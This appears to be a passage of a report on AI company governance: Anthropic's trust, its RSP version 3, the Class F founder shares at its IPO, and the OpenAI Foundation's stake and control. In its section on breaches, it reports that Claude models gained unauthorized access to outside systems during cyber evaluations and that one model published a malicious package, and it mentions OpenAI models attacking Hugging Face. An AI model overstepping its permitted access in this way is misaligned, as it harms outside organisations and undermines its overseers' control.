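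If the second reading is right, the trust could not block anything for most of the year, because it had no majority. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with a decision might not be able to remove a majority of the directors.

### Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

The change that most needed an independent check was version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on February 24. The RSP links model capabilities to safeguards. Version 3 dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for a model. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on disclosure, through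 roadmaps of planned safety work and reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic mainly argued that a careful developer that stopped alone would leave the field to less careful ones, which might make the world less safe. This serious argument follows from the founders' belief that a company has to be at the frontier to influence safety. But accepting it would also remove most of the value of a pledge to pause, because a company loses most by stopping when the race is close, and a promise that lapses at that point will rarely constrain it.

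Under earlier versions of the policy, the board approved changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees presumably knew about version 3 before it took effect. Their advice is not public. There were only three trustees, and Cuéllar had been one for less than five weeks. The trust had probably chosen three of the six directors, and if those three had objected, they could at least have forced a tied vote.

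The trustees' silence has two plausible explanations. They may have accepted Anthropic's argument, as thoughtful people could, in which case the trust did its job. Or they may have objected privately and lost, which would mean the trust could not protect the company's best-known safety promise. The public cannot tell which happened. A short public statement of the trustees' reasons would have settled the question without revealing anything confidential.

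The trust may have gained some powers in exchange. According to *The Filing*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community, the trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, approve the choice of reviewers, and receive regular safety briefings. These rights would help with the trustees' lack of technical expertise, since an outside reviewer could ask questions they might miss. However, the post is a weak source for the details of a legal arrangement, and the rights it describes would not let the trust stop a release after a bad review.

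### The restricted release of Mythos

In April Anthropic announced that it would restrict access to its Claude Mythos model because the model would be a powerful tool for hackers. Internal tests had shown that it could discover and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On June 9 the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards against dangerous uses in hacking, biology and chemistry. As of November, only selected partners could use the original Mythos, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

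The delay of Mythos is the only decision of the year for which an outside expert has publicly given the trust some credit. Gadinis told NPR that the trust and the founders were aligned, and that this had helped them delay the release for several months. He did not describe anything the trustees had done, so he may have been inferring their influence from the outcome. Under the policy in force before February, the trustees received reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. If version 3 of the policy kept that practice, they may have seen the test results for Mythos.

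Even if Gadinis is right, the Mythos decision was easy for the trust because management itself wanted to restrict the model, so the trustees didn't have to overrule anyone. Gadinis added that Anthropic's leaders believed they were ahead of their competitors at the time. Version 3 of the RSP makes such a lead a condition for pausing. This suggests that the company might decide differently about an equally dangerous model if a competitor had just released one, which is when the trust's independence would matter most.

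### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic supplies its models to US defense and intelligence agencies through the software company Palantir. In its talks with the Pentagon, it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the talks broke down in February. President Trump then ordered the government to end its contracts with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

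Dario Amodei gave a different reason for each refusal. He argued that current AI was too unreliable to control weapons without human involvement, and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. The first reason is a judgment about safety and the second is political, though the second is also relevant to a company with a duty to benefit humanity.

The trust had no formal vote on the contract, and its known notice rights would not cover an ordinary dispute with a customer. Fontaine had experience in national security policy and Liddell in the Trump White House, so management would have been foolish not to ask them for advice, but whether it did is unknown. No trustee needed to force the decision, because Anthropic's leaders were willing to lose the business.

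The trust may still have made that decision easier. If investors had been angry about the lost revenue, they could not have voted out the directors the trust had elected. But the trust does not protect Anthropic from a government that can cancel its contracts and discourage other customers from dealing with it.

Anthropic's earlier decision to work with Palantir raises a harder question for the trustees. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, questioned in NPR how work connected with military targeting fits a mission to benefit humanity. The trustees could reasonably disagree with her, because a democracy's armed forces may need good AI. But they have not publicly explained how they think the mission applies to such contracts.

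### The breaches and the partial pause

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anadolu Agency reported the next day that the models had breached three organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. According to Reuters, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

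On August 31, Anthropic described its response in a post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, while other training continued. It paused this training to improve its controls before letting models practice again in settings where they could do damage. Anthropic also planned an independent review with METR, the research organization that had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

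These incidents fell within the trust's purpose. Anthropic had expected its trustees to concentrate on extreme events, and models that attack outsiders during a safety test are an early warning of one. But the trust was particularly weak that summer. It had four trustees when Anthropic disclosed the breaches and three by mid-August, and the trust's directors held only half the board seats.

If the trustees received regular safety briefings, those would have told them of the breaches. It is unclear whether they heard before the public did, asked for the pause, or thought it should have been longer. OpenAI at least announced that its safety committee was overseeing the review of its own incident. Anthropic could similarly say whether the trustees approved METR as the reviewer and will receive METR's full findings.

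Within six months of dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic paused without any publicly known pressure from the trust. Management was evidently still willing to accept some delay. But the pause was short and partial, and it followed embarrassing incidents at a time when OpenAI was also pausing, so Anthropic risked less than it would have by stopping alone.

### Embedded evaluators

In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." Dario Amodei responded in an essay, calling for the whole industry to slow down. He proposed that AI companies coordinate the pace of development and let independent evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

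Both here and in the argument for version 3 of the RSP, Amodei treated the speed of development as a problem that one company cannot solve by stopping alone. Using evaluators is a step that Anthropic could take by itself without much weakening its competitive position.

A worrying early result came from METR, which found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). According to NPR, METR also found no clear bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would soon slow this progress.

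The trust's formal role in the commitment is unknown, and there is no public sign that the trustees proposed it. They could still benefit from it more than anyone, because they otherwise depend on management for information. Evaluators inside the company could tell them how quickly models are improving and whether safeguards are keeping up, but only if the evaluators reported to the trustees directly, before Anthropic decided what to publish.

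On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident they were safe. The promise is broader than anything in version 3 of the RSP as Semafor described it, because it does not depend on Anthropic having a lead over competitors. But it is only a statement by the chief executive. If Amodei later broke it, the trustees could question him at a board meeting, but they would need a majority of directors to hold him to it.

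### The board's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's October registration statement shows that its board has a safety and risk committee. KSL reports that Narasimhan and Liddell serve on it, and that Reed Hastings is the board's lead independent director. The committee gives the trust's directors a regular place to examine safety questions, which is useful because they also have other jobs.

Anthropic's committee has a similar name to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but it belongs to the company rather than the owner. Anthropic's board gives the committee its authority and could ordinarily change its duties or membership. The trustees are not members and cannot tell it what to conclude.

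When deciding whether to delay a dangerous model, Narasimhan and Liddell have a legal duty to give some weight to what the delay would cost stockholders, which the members of OpenAI's committee must ignore.

Suppose both committees concluded that a new model needed another two months of testing, and both chief executives disagreed. OpenAI's committee could require the company to hold back the model. Anthropic's committee has no publicly known power to do the same, so it would probably have to persuade the full board. Under the rules in force before the listing, Dario Amodei could have cast the deciding vote if the board had split evenly.

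Anthropic's arrangement has some advantages over OpenAI's. As directors, Narasimhan and Liddell can question management and vote on the company's budget and leadership, whereas Kolter and Christiano can only observe OpenAI Group's board meetings. If the trust elected them both, Narasimhan and Liddell also have more protection from the people they oversee, because Anthropic's founders and investors cannot vote them off the board without cause. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, answers to a Foundation board made up mostly of OpenAI Group's directors.

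## Control after a stock-market listing

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, when its trust had no majority on the board. For the offering, the company created a share that gives its seven co-founders more votes on general matters than all other stockholders combined. The trust kept its Class T share, but it now probably needs the founders' cooperation to fill a board seat it could previously fill alone.

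### The terms of the offering

Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), it amended the statement on November 2 and set a price range of $70 to $78 a share on November 10. Investors then ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, and Anthropic set the final price at $83 on November 18.

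Anthropic sold 956.35 million new shares and the co-founders sold 23.65 million of their own, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. The sale raised $81.3 billion, including about $2 billion from the founders' shares. Six technology companies, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock privately. At the offering price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' stock options and restricted shares.

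Class A shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19 and closed that day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The banks that managed the sale had an option to buy up to 147 million more shares, which would raise another $12.2 billion (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). Those shares would dilute the votes of other Class A holders but not the powers of the founders or the trust.

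### The five classes

The table combines the terms on the cover of the registration statement with details from KSL, Ortutay and thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights | How it converts or ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other ordinary stockholders | One per share | Full | Does not convert |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A when the holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer |
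| T | The trust, which has one share | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with a restriction on one seat | None | The trust cannot sell it |
| F | Founder LLC, which has one share | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None | Ends once most co-founders have left |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None | Ends with Class F |

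The members of Founder LLC are the seven co-founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express, and the majority decides how all of the share's votes are cast. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote. If two founders left and the share remained in force, three of the remaining five could do so.

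The percentage is fixed, so the number of votes attached to the Class F share changes with the number of Class A votes. If Class A stockholders had 10 billion votes, the Class F share would carry about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issued another 2 billion Class A shares, the Class F share would carry about 12.05 billion.

This makes Class F more durable than the ten-vote shares that founders hold at some other technology companies. Those founders lose votes when they sell stock, and new share issues dilute the votes they keep. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the prospectus warns that the voting rights of Founder LLC and the trust do not depend on an economic stake and that dilution will not reduce them. Anthropic's founders could therefore sell most of their Class A shares without reducing their control.

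### Electing directors

If Vas Narasimhan, whom the trust elected in April, retires from the board, the trustees choose his successor by voting their Class T share as a unit. Neither the founders' 50.1% nor the public's votes count in this election.

The trust can fill three of the seven seats this way. Ortutay explains that it only nominates the seventh director and cannot appoint or remove that person without the nominating committee's consent. The Tech Portal nevertheless credits the trust with four seats, and the registration statement implies the same by referring to a majority.

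If the trust nominated an AI safety researcher who wanted slower development, the committee could reject the nominee and the seat might stay empty. The other six directors could then split three to three between those the trust chose and those it did not. If the chief executive still had the power to break ties, Dario Amodei would have the deciding vote. Without that power, a tied motion would normally fail, so the trust's three directors could not order management to stop a release.

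The founders' influence over the nominating committee depends on Anthropic's status as a "controlled company," Nasdaq's term for a company in which one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq exempts such companies from some of its rules, including the requirement to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect a majority of the board, and the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee, according to KSL. The trust's power to elect a majority therefore legally allows a co-founder to sit on the committee that may reject the trust's fourth director. The audit and compensation committees still consist entirely of independent directors.

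The founders decide who fills the other three seats. Daniela Amodei, for example, would win reelection by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every other stockholder opposed her, provided that at least four members of Founder LLC supported her. According to Protos, the prospectus warns buyers of Class A stock that they cannot change the result of such an election "regardless of how they vote." Before the listing, investors from Anthropic's later funding rounds elected one director. The founders can apparently now fill that seat too, so they choose as many directors as the trust does.

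### Changing the trust's rights

The old override let stockholders change the trust without its consent if three groups of them each agreed or if 85% of the general votes were in favor. Two of those groups held preferred stock, which startups usually convert into common stock when they list, so Anthropic needed a new rule. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust (thezvi).

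"Overrule" could mean removing a director the trust has elected. The cover of Anthropic's registration statement gives the trust the authority to do this and excludes the trust's directors from the elections in which Class F votes. However, the trust has this authority only "generally", so there may be exceptions. "Overrule" cannot mean reversing a decision about a model, because stockholders do not vote on releases and the trustees do not make those decisions.

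The override most plausibly means that the founders and employees can change or end the trust's rights. They could not normally do this by amending the certificate of incorporation, because the trust could block the amendment in its separate class vote. An override would work only if the certificate or the trust agreement already contained terms that took effect when enough founders and employees voted for them.

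The existence of Class E supports Mowshowitz's reading. The founders already have a majority of the general votes, so they would not need employees' votes on anything a simple majority could decide. Class E makes more sense if some acts require the employees' separate approval or a larger majority than the founders have. This is an inference from the share structure, however. The cover describes Class E's subject only as "certain limited matters," and neither the cover nor Mowshowitz's list of main findings gives a threshold for overruling the trust.

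If the override requires a simple majority of each class, four founders and the holders of just over half of the Class E votes could end the trust's control of the board. If it requires three-quarters of the Class E votes, employees with a little over a quarter of those votes could block the override even if all seven founders supported it.

Employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi. The most influence therefore goes to people who have given up part of their own gains, and some may care more about the mission than about a product launch. But a higher share price would also help their charities, and they work for the people who would be asking for their votes. In 2023, almost all OpenAI employees sided with the chief executive against the board that had dismissed him.

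Fried and Reiter defended the old override as a way for investors to restrain reckless trustees. Since the listing, investors can no longer win any general vote without Founder LLC. If Mowshowitz is right, the restraint on trustees now comes mainly from the company's own leaders.

The trust agreement and the Voting Agreement are the two documents that could settle the question, but loops listed both as unpublished in early October. A company that sells shares to the public must file its certificate and certain material contracts with its registration statement. It is unclear whether Anthropic included the trust agreement. The Voting Agreement may matter less from now on, since private companies' voting agreements usually end when the companies list.

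The new restriction on the seventh seat reduced a right that belonged to Class T, so the trustees presumably agreed to it. They may have considered it a fair exchange for protection against investors, or they may have expected the founders to use their consent right sparingly. The trust apparently gave up its ability to secure a board majority on its own while one of its seats was vacant.

### If Class F or Class T ends

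Class F will end once most of the co-founders are no longer involved, and Class E will end with it. The public's Class A shares would then decide general votes, including elections for the three seats that the founders now control. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. But he expects this change to come well after the runaway progress in AI that the company anticipates, so the founders would probably still be in control when Anthropic made its most consequential decisions.

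When Class F ends, Anthropic's board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term (KSL), with one group up for election each year. On a board of seven, split two, two and three, a hostile investor who won every seat up for election would still need two annual elections to gain a majority.

This staggered board would add little protection while the trust still elected most of the directors, since a hostile investor could not win those seats. It would matter much more if Class T had also ended. It could slow the trustees down if it applied to the directors they elect, because under Delaware law stockholders can normally remove members of a staggered board only for cause. The certificate could avoid this by letting the trust remove its directors at any time.

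Anthropic has also planned for the end of its Class T stock, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the stock, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Those provisions would be a weak substitute for the trust because they leave directors wide discretion.

If Class T ceased to exist, the general stockholders would presumably elect the whole board, and the founders would control that vote as long as Class F lasted. The founders would therefore gain the most power from ending the trust, and on Mowshowitz's reading they are also one of the two groups whose votes could end it.

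### Do the founders' votes protect the mission?

The argument for Class F starts with the financial pressure now on Anthropic. The company recorded an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months (The Tech Portal). If it delayed an important model for six months, it would still have to pay for the computers. If the share price then fell, investors could demand an earlier release, but they could not replace any directors to get it.

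The founders' votes also protect the company against takeovers. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, gives Twitter as an example (Ortutay). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run it, their duty to stockholders would have required them to accept his offer because it was so high. Public benefit corporation law lets Anthropic's directors consider more than the price. If they approved a sale, the founders could still vote it down.

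Class F arguably also protects the trust. Under the old rules, further share issues might have left the founders with too few votes to block an override. With Class F, they keep 50.1% of the votes for as long as the share lasts. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* adds that the arrangement spreads power among seven people, whereas SpaceX's listing concentrated it in Musk. The seven have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

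On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure" over safety (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). His promise to resist business pressure is more believable because investors cannot vote him out, but this also means they cannot remove him if he breaks it.

Investors sometimes want more safety than managers do. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activist shareholders who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. The Straits Times cites this as a warning about leaders who can ignore their investors. Anthropic's stockholders could also be ignored if they thought the company was taking too much risk with its models.

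A more basic objection is that the founders run the company the trust is supposed to check, and one of them, Daniela Amodei, chairs its board. The seven founders own a great deal of Class A stock and may have to keep much of it for up to a year after the listing, so they stand to lose money if delaying a launch lowers the share price. The trust's designers wanted a stockholder that would gain nothing from an early launch, and Founder LLC's members do not fit that description.

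Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus also gives reason to doubt that the founders would use their freedom to slow down (thezvi). He concludes that Anthropic will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too, and he describes its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, which the company considers necessary to keep up with its rivals. If he is right, the founders' votes mainly protect a strategy of staying at the frontier. That may be the best strategy for safety, but an independent owner has little value unless it can disagree with the company's strategy.

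The founders' votes help in a dispute between Anthropic and its investors but do harm in one between the trust and Anthropic's management. The second kind of dispute matters more for judging the trust. Before Class F existed, the trust could elect a majority of directors and investors could not remove them, so it had considerable protection from investors. But it lacked independence from management, and the restriction on the seventh seat has made that problem worse.

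The listing may still help the trustees learn about risks. Gadinis expects investors' questions and securities law to bring out much more information about the company (Ortutay). If a trustee learned from a public filing about a risk that management had played down, they could use the trust's right to request more information.

### OpenAI's planned offering

OpenAI has prepared for a listing but has not set a date. On June 8 it announced that it had submitted a confidential registration statement, which lets regulators review a company's plans before the public sees them. It said that it expected the news to leak and that some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that it "will be a public company in 2027," but did not rule out an earlier date (Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an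 ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026)).

In a September interview with Fortune, Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026, citing the work it still had to do on safety and alignment. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reported that the company would not rush to go public. It could afford to wait, having raised $122 billion in March. When Anthropic listed in November, OpenAI was still not expected to list before 2027.

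The Foundation's right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors should survive a listing, because it lasts as long as the Foundation keeps its OpenAI Class N stock. By contrast, venture investors often lose their special rights at a listing because their preferred shares convert into ordinary ones.

OpenAI Group would probably qualify as a controlled company too, since the Foundation appoints its whole board. Nasdaq's rules would then let it put managers on its nominating committee. It would have less freedom than Anthropic in choosing directors, because the restructuring agreements separately require most of them to be independent.

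The safety committee's approval right is less secure because it rests on a contract. A share sale does not normally end a company's contracts, so this one should continue unless its unpublished terms provide otherwise. But the Foundation and OpenAI Group could agree to amend it before the offering, perhaps to reassure investors that the committee would not delay an important product. They would have to tell California's attorney general about any material amendment.

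OpenAI would probably have to publish the contract, or at least describe it in detail, because investors would want to know who can stop the company from selling its main product. The public could then learn whether OpenAI Group must ask the committee before every major release. After the listing, a halt long enough to affect the share price would also be hard to keep secret, unlike the two delays Kolter revealed in court.

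OpenAI would need the Foundation's consent for the offering if it sold shares with votes on directors (other than some Class B stock), changed its mission, or altered its charter in a way that particularly harmed the Foundation. The Foundation could refuse to let OpenAI give Altman a share like Anthropic's Class F, with a majority of the votes for some directors.

The OpenAI Foundation's directors would have to be willing to do so, and nine of the 11 also sit on the board of the company that would be making the request. They would also have to notify California's attorney general before approving a change that materially weakened the Class N stock. Anthropic had no comparable duty before it gave its founders a say over the trust's fourth director.

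## Falling economic stakes and unchanged votes

When a company sells new shares, each existing stockholder owns a smaller percentage of it, an effect called dilution. OpenAI raised a very large sum in 2026, so the Foundation probably owns less than the 26% of OpenAI Group it held in October 2025, though the stake's dollar value has risen. The Foundation still appoints all of the company's directors, because that power comes from its Class N stock, not from the size of its stake. Anthropic's trust has no economic stake to dilute.

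### The Foundation's stake after October 2025

The last documented figure for the Foundation's share of OpenAI is 26%, which OpenAI reported for the closing of the restructuring, when the stake was worth about $130 billion. The Foundation's next tax filing valued its holdings on December 31, 2025, at about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the filing, which notes that the 26% excludes those rights. Dividing the full $167 billion by the company's value would therefore overstate the Foundation's stake. If the Foundation still owned 26% at the end of the year, its equity implies that the company was worth about $539 billion.

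In March 2026 OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. According to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*, the $122 billion includes commitments as well as cash, and $35 billion of Amazon's share depends on future conditions. The announcement therefore doesn't provide enough information to calculate the Foundation's exact percentage stake.

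If the Foundation bought no shares in the round and OpenAI issued no others after October, the Foundation's 26% stake would have fallen to roughly 22.3% had investors paid the whole $122 billion for new shares, or about 23.2% without Amazon's conditional $35 billion. The stake would be worth about $190 billion either way. Shares issued to employees would lower the percentage further.

Two published values are close to that estimate, though neither source gave a percentage. The 2026 article *Is OpenAI's new foundation a $180 billion distraction?* valued the Foundation at about $180 billion, and in September Not For Private Gain put its equity at close to $200 billion.

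| Date | Percentage of OpenAI Group | Value | Directors the Foundation appoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 26% | About $130 billion | All |
| December 31, 2025 | Not published | $140.2 billion, plus $26.8 billion in rights to shares | All |
| September 2026 | Not published | Close to $200 billion | All |

### What dilution changes

If OpenAI Group sells new shares that make up 10% of the enlarged total, existing holders are left with 90% of the company, so the Foundation's stake falls from 26% to 23.4%. A second sale in the same proportion reduces it to 21.1%.

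The Foundation does not lose money if new investors pay a fair price for their shares. Its 26% of a company worth $500 billion is worth $130 billion. New investors would pay about $55.6 billion for a tenth of the enlarged company, raising the company's value to about $555.6 billion. The Foundation's stake would fall to 23.4% but would still be worth $130 billion.

Dilution does weaken the Foundation's vote as a stockholder on removing directors. The Foundation alone appoints directors, but OpenAI Group's stockholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote. The table shows how two such sales would affect that vote, assuming one vote per share and that every holder votes.

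| Illustrative case | Foundation's stake | Directors it appoints | Share of other holders' votes needed to remove a director |
|---|---|---|---|
| At closing | 26% | All | 90% |
| After one sale | 23.4% | All | 87% |
| After two sales | 21.1% | All | 84% |

After two sales, the Foundation would need allies with about 12% of the total vote to block a removal, up from about 7% at closing. The loss is modest because the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

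### The proposal to give the government 5%

A gift of shares costs existing holders more than a sale does, because the company receives no cash. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government 5% of the company. Altman raised the idea in early talks with the Trump administration as a way for the public to share in the gains from AI, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading developers could give up stakes of the same size, though it was unclear whether they would agree.

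The proposal apparently changed over more than a year of discussions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes a donated stake of 1% to 5% that would go into a public wealth fund at no cost to taxpayers. The News International's *OpenAI seeks to hand Trump administration a 5% stake under new proposal* compares the fund to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

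OpenAI's 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the March valuation. According to Not For Private Gain, the company had not said as of September whether it would issue new shares or transfer existing ones, possibly including the Foundation's. If the Foundation still owned 26% and OpenAI issued new shares, the gift would reduce the Foundation's stake to 24.7% and cost it about $11 billion, while other holders would bear the remaining $31.5 billion or so. If all the shares came from the Foundation, its stake would fall to 21% and it would lose the full $42.6 billion.

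Not For Private Gain objects that the second arrangement would give OpenAI an advantage over its competitors, whose investors would pay for their companies' gifts. The arrangement would also use a charity's assets to ease political pressure on a business. The Foundation's directors would have to explain how this served the mission, and an attorney general could challenge them in court.

Either way, the Foundation would still appoint the directors, and a gift of new Anthropic shares would not change the trust's powers. But the government would gain a financial interest in companies it may need to restrain. If a safety rule reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the public fund would lose about $426 million on its OpenAI shares, and more if the rule also reduced the value of the other companies in the fund.

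### Grants that depend on the share price

The Foundation's stake is meant to pay for its charitable work. When the restructuring closed, Taylor said that the more the company succeeds, the more the stake is worth and the more the Foundation can give away. Before the restructuring, it had little to give. The nonprofit made $7.6 million in grants in 2024, when it received $4,433 in contributions, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It started 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

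The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025 and promised in March 2026 to give at least $1 billion over the next year. ITHome reported that by early December the Foundation had approved commitments of that size over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The $25 billion it committed at the time of the restructuring has no deadline.

These sums are small relative to the Foundation's wealth. Not For Private Gain points out that $1 billion is less than 1% of the Foundation's assets, while private foundations must by law pay out about 5% a year. That rule does not apply to the Foundation, which is not a private foundation, but 5% of its year-end holdings would have been more than $8 billion.

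Most of the Foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock. Verdict described the company as still unprofitable, so it is unlikely to pay dividends soon, and the Foundation will probably have to sell shares to pay for large grants. The $25 billion commitment equals about 18% of the Foundation's equity at the end of 2025. If the share price halved, the same commitment would take about 36%.

The price could fall. In December EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections.

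*The Chronicle of Philanthropy*'s "Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge" reports that some nonprofit advocates worry the arrangement could become a model for a new kind of corporate philanthropy. One of the Foundation's grants gives some support to this concern. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI. According to Not For Private Gain, Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from company funds. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's grant saved the company money without increasing RAISE US's funding.

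### What caution costs each owner

If a delay cut the value of an $852 billion company by 1%, or about $8.5 billion, an owner with 26% would lose about $2.2 billion. Anthropic's trust would lose nothing from the same percentage fall at Anthropic. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how much a particular delay would cost.

The Foundation has more money at stake than it did at closing, because the company's value has risen faster than dilution has reduced the Foundation's percentage. A 1% fall in the company's value would have cost the Foundation $1.3 billion at closing. With 22.3% of an $852 billion company, it would lose about $1.9 billion.

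The loss would reduce the Foundation's future grants, not its directors' own wealth, although some directors have business interests in OpenAI's success. It would have little effect on grants for many years, because at $1 billion a year the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 would last more than 150 years even if they never grew. The loss is therefore a weak argument against a delay while the Foundation spends so little. The argument would be stronger if the Foundation planned to spend most of its wealth within a few years, as it might if its directors expected AGI soon.

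A financial stake can also give an owner reason to be cautious. Suppose delaying a release costs 1% of the company's value but reduces the chance of an accident that would cost 20% of it. Stockholders gain on average if the delay reduces that chance by more than five percentage points, whether they own 26% of the company or a single share. This calculation omits harm to outsiders that never costs the company money, so an owner who considered only its stake would release a model too early whenever other people would bear most of the damage. The Foundation's duty to the mission should lead it to delay in those cases, though it would lose money each time.

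A large stake also gives its owner a reason to watch the company and the means to pay for it. The Foundation could spend $100 million a year on engineers to check OpenAI's safety work and recover the cost if they prevented a loss of about 0.05% of the company's value. The stake also lets the Foundation sue over OpenAI's public benefit duties, which Anthropic's trust could not do alone over Anthropic's.

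However, the Foundation does not appear to have used this advantage, since it had no known oversight staff by September 2026. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that people tend to focus on what OpenAI's wealth will pay for, but that whether the company's product serves humanity is equally important.

Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, lose no money if a delay costs the company billions, but they also have no financial incentive to find problems early. The trust has no endowment to pay for its own experts. The trustees would presumably be paid the same whether they studied every risk report or skimmed them, so their diligence depends on their conscience, their reputation and the other trustees, who decide whether to reelect them.

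### Controllers with small stakes

Economists have studied the separation of votes from economic stakes for decades, mainly because they worry about controllers who enrich themselves. *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000) models how a controller's decisions change as its stake shrinks. In a simplified version, a decision costs the company *L* and gives the controller a private benefit *B*. A controller that owns a fraction *s* of the company bears only *s* × *L*, so it gains whenever *B* is greater than *s* × *L*.

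If the decision costs the company $100 million, a controller with a 26% stake comes out ahead only if its private benefit exceeds $26 million. With a 2% stake, the benefit must exceed $2 million, and with no stake, the controller gains from any private benefit.

Evidence from ordinary companies fits this logic. *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings* (Claessens, Djankov and colleagues, 2002) studied 1,301 listed companies in eight East Asian economies and found that companies were worth more when their largest owner had a larger economic stake, and less when that owner's votes exceeded its stake. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) examined US companies with two classes of stock. Where the gap between insiders' votes and economic stakes was wider, chief executives received higher pay and companies more often made acquisitions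 that reduced stockholders' wealth.

These studies found correlations, and companies that choose unequal votes may differ from others in ways the researchers could not fully measure. The studies also judged success by what stockholders gained or lost, so a delay that protected the public at stockholders' expense would count as a failure.

The findings apply more closely to Anthropic's co-founders than to its trust. According to Weinberg and Pau, Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic in August, and he has said that the seven co-founders own roughly equal shares, so together they had about 14%. Mark Zuckerberg similarly controls more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares. People who run a company can use their votes to protect their jobs, their pay or a favorite project. The trustees hold no executive positions and have fewer ways to benefit, although one took a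 senior job at Anthropic.

For the trust, the model's *B* is mainly a benefit to the public. Since *s* is zero, the trustees could support a delay that cost investors billions, even if the gain in safety were small. Anthropic's founders wanted an owner that was free to do this. Investors have reason to fear that freedom, because the trustees would bear none of the cost if they were wrong.
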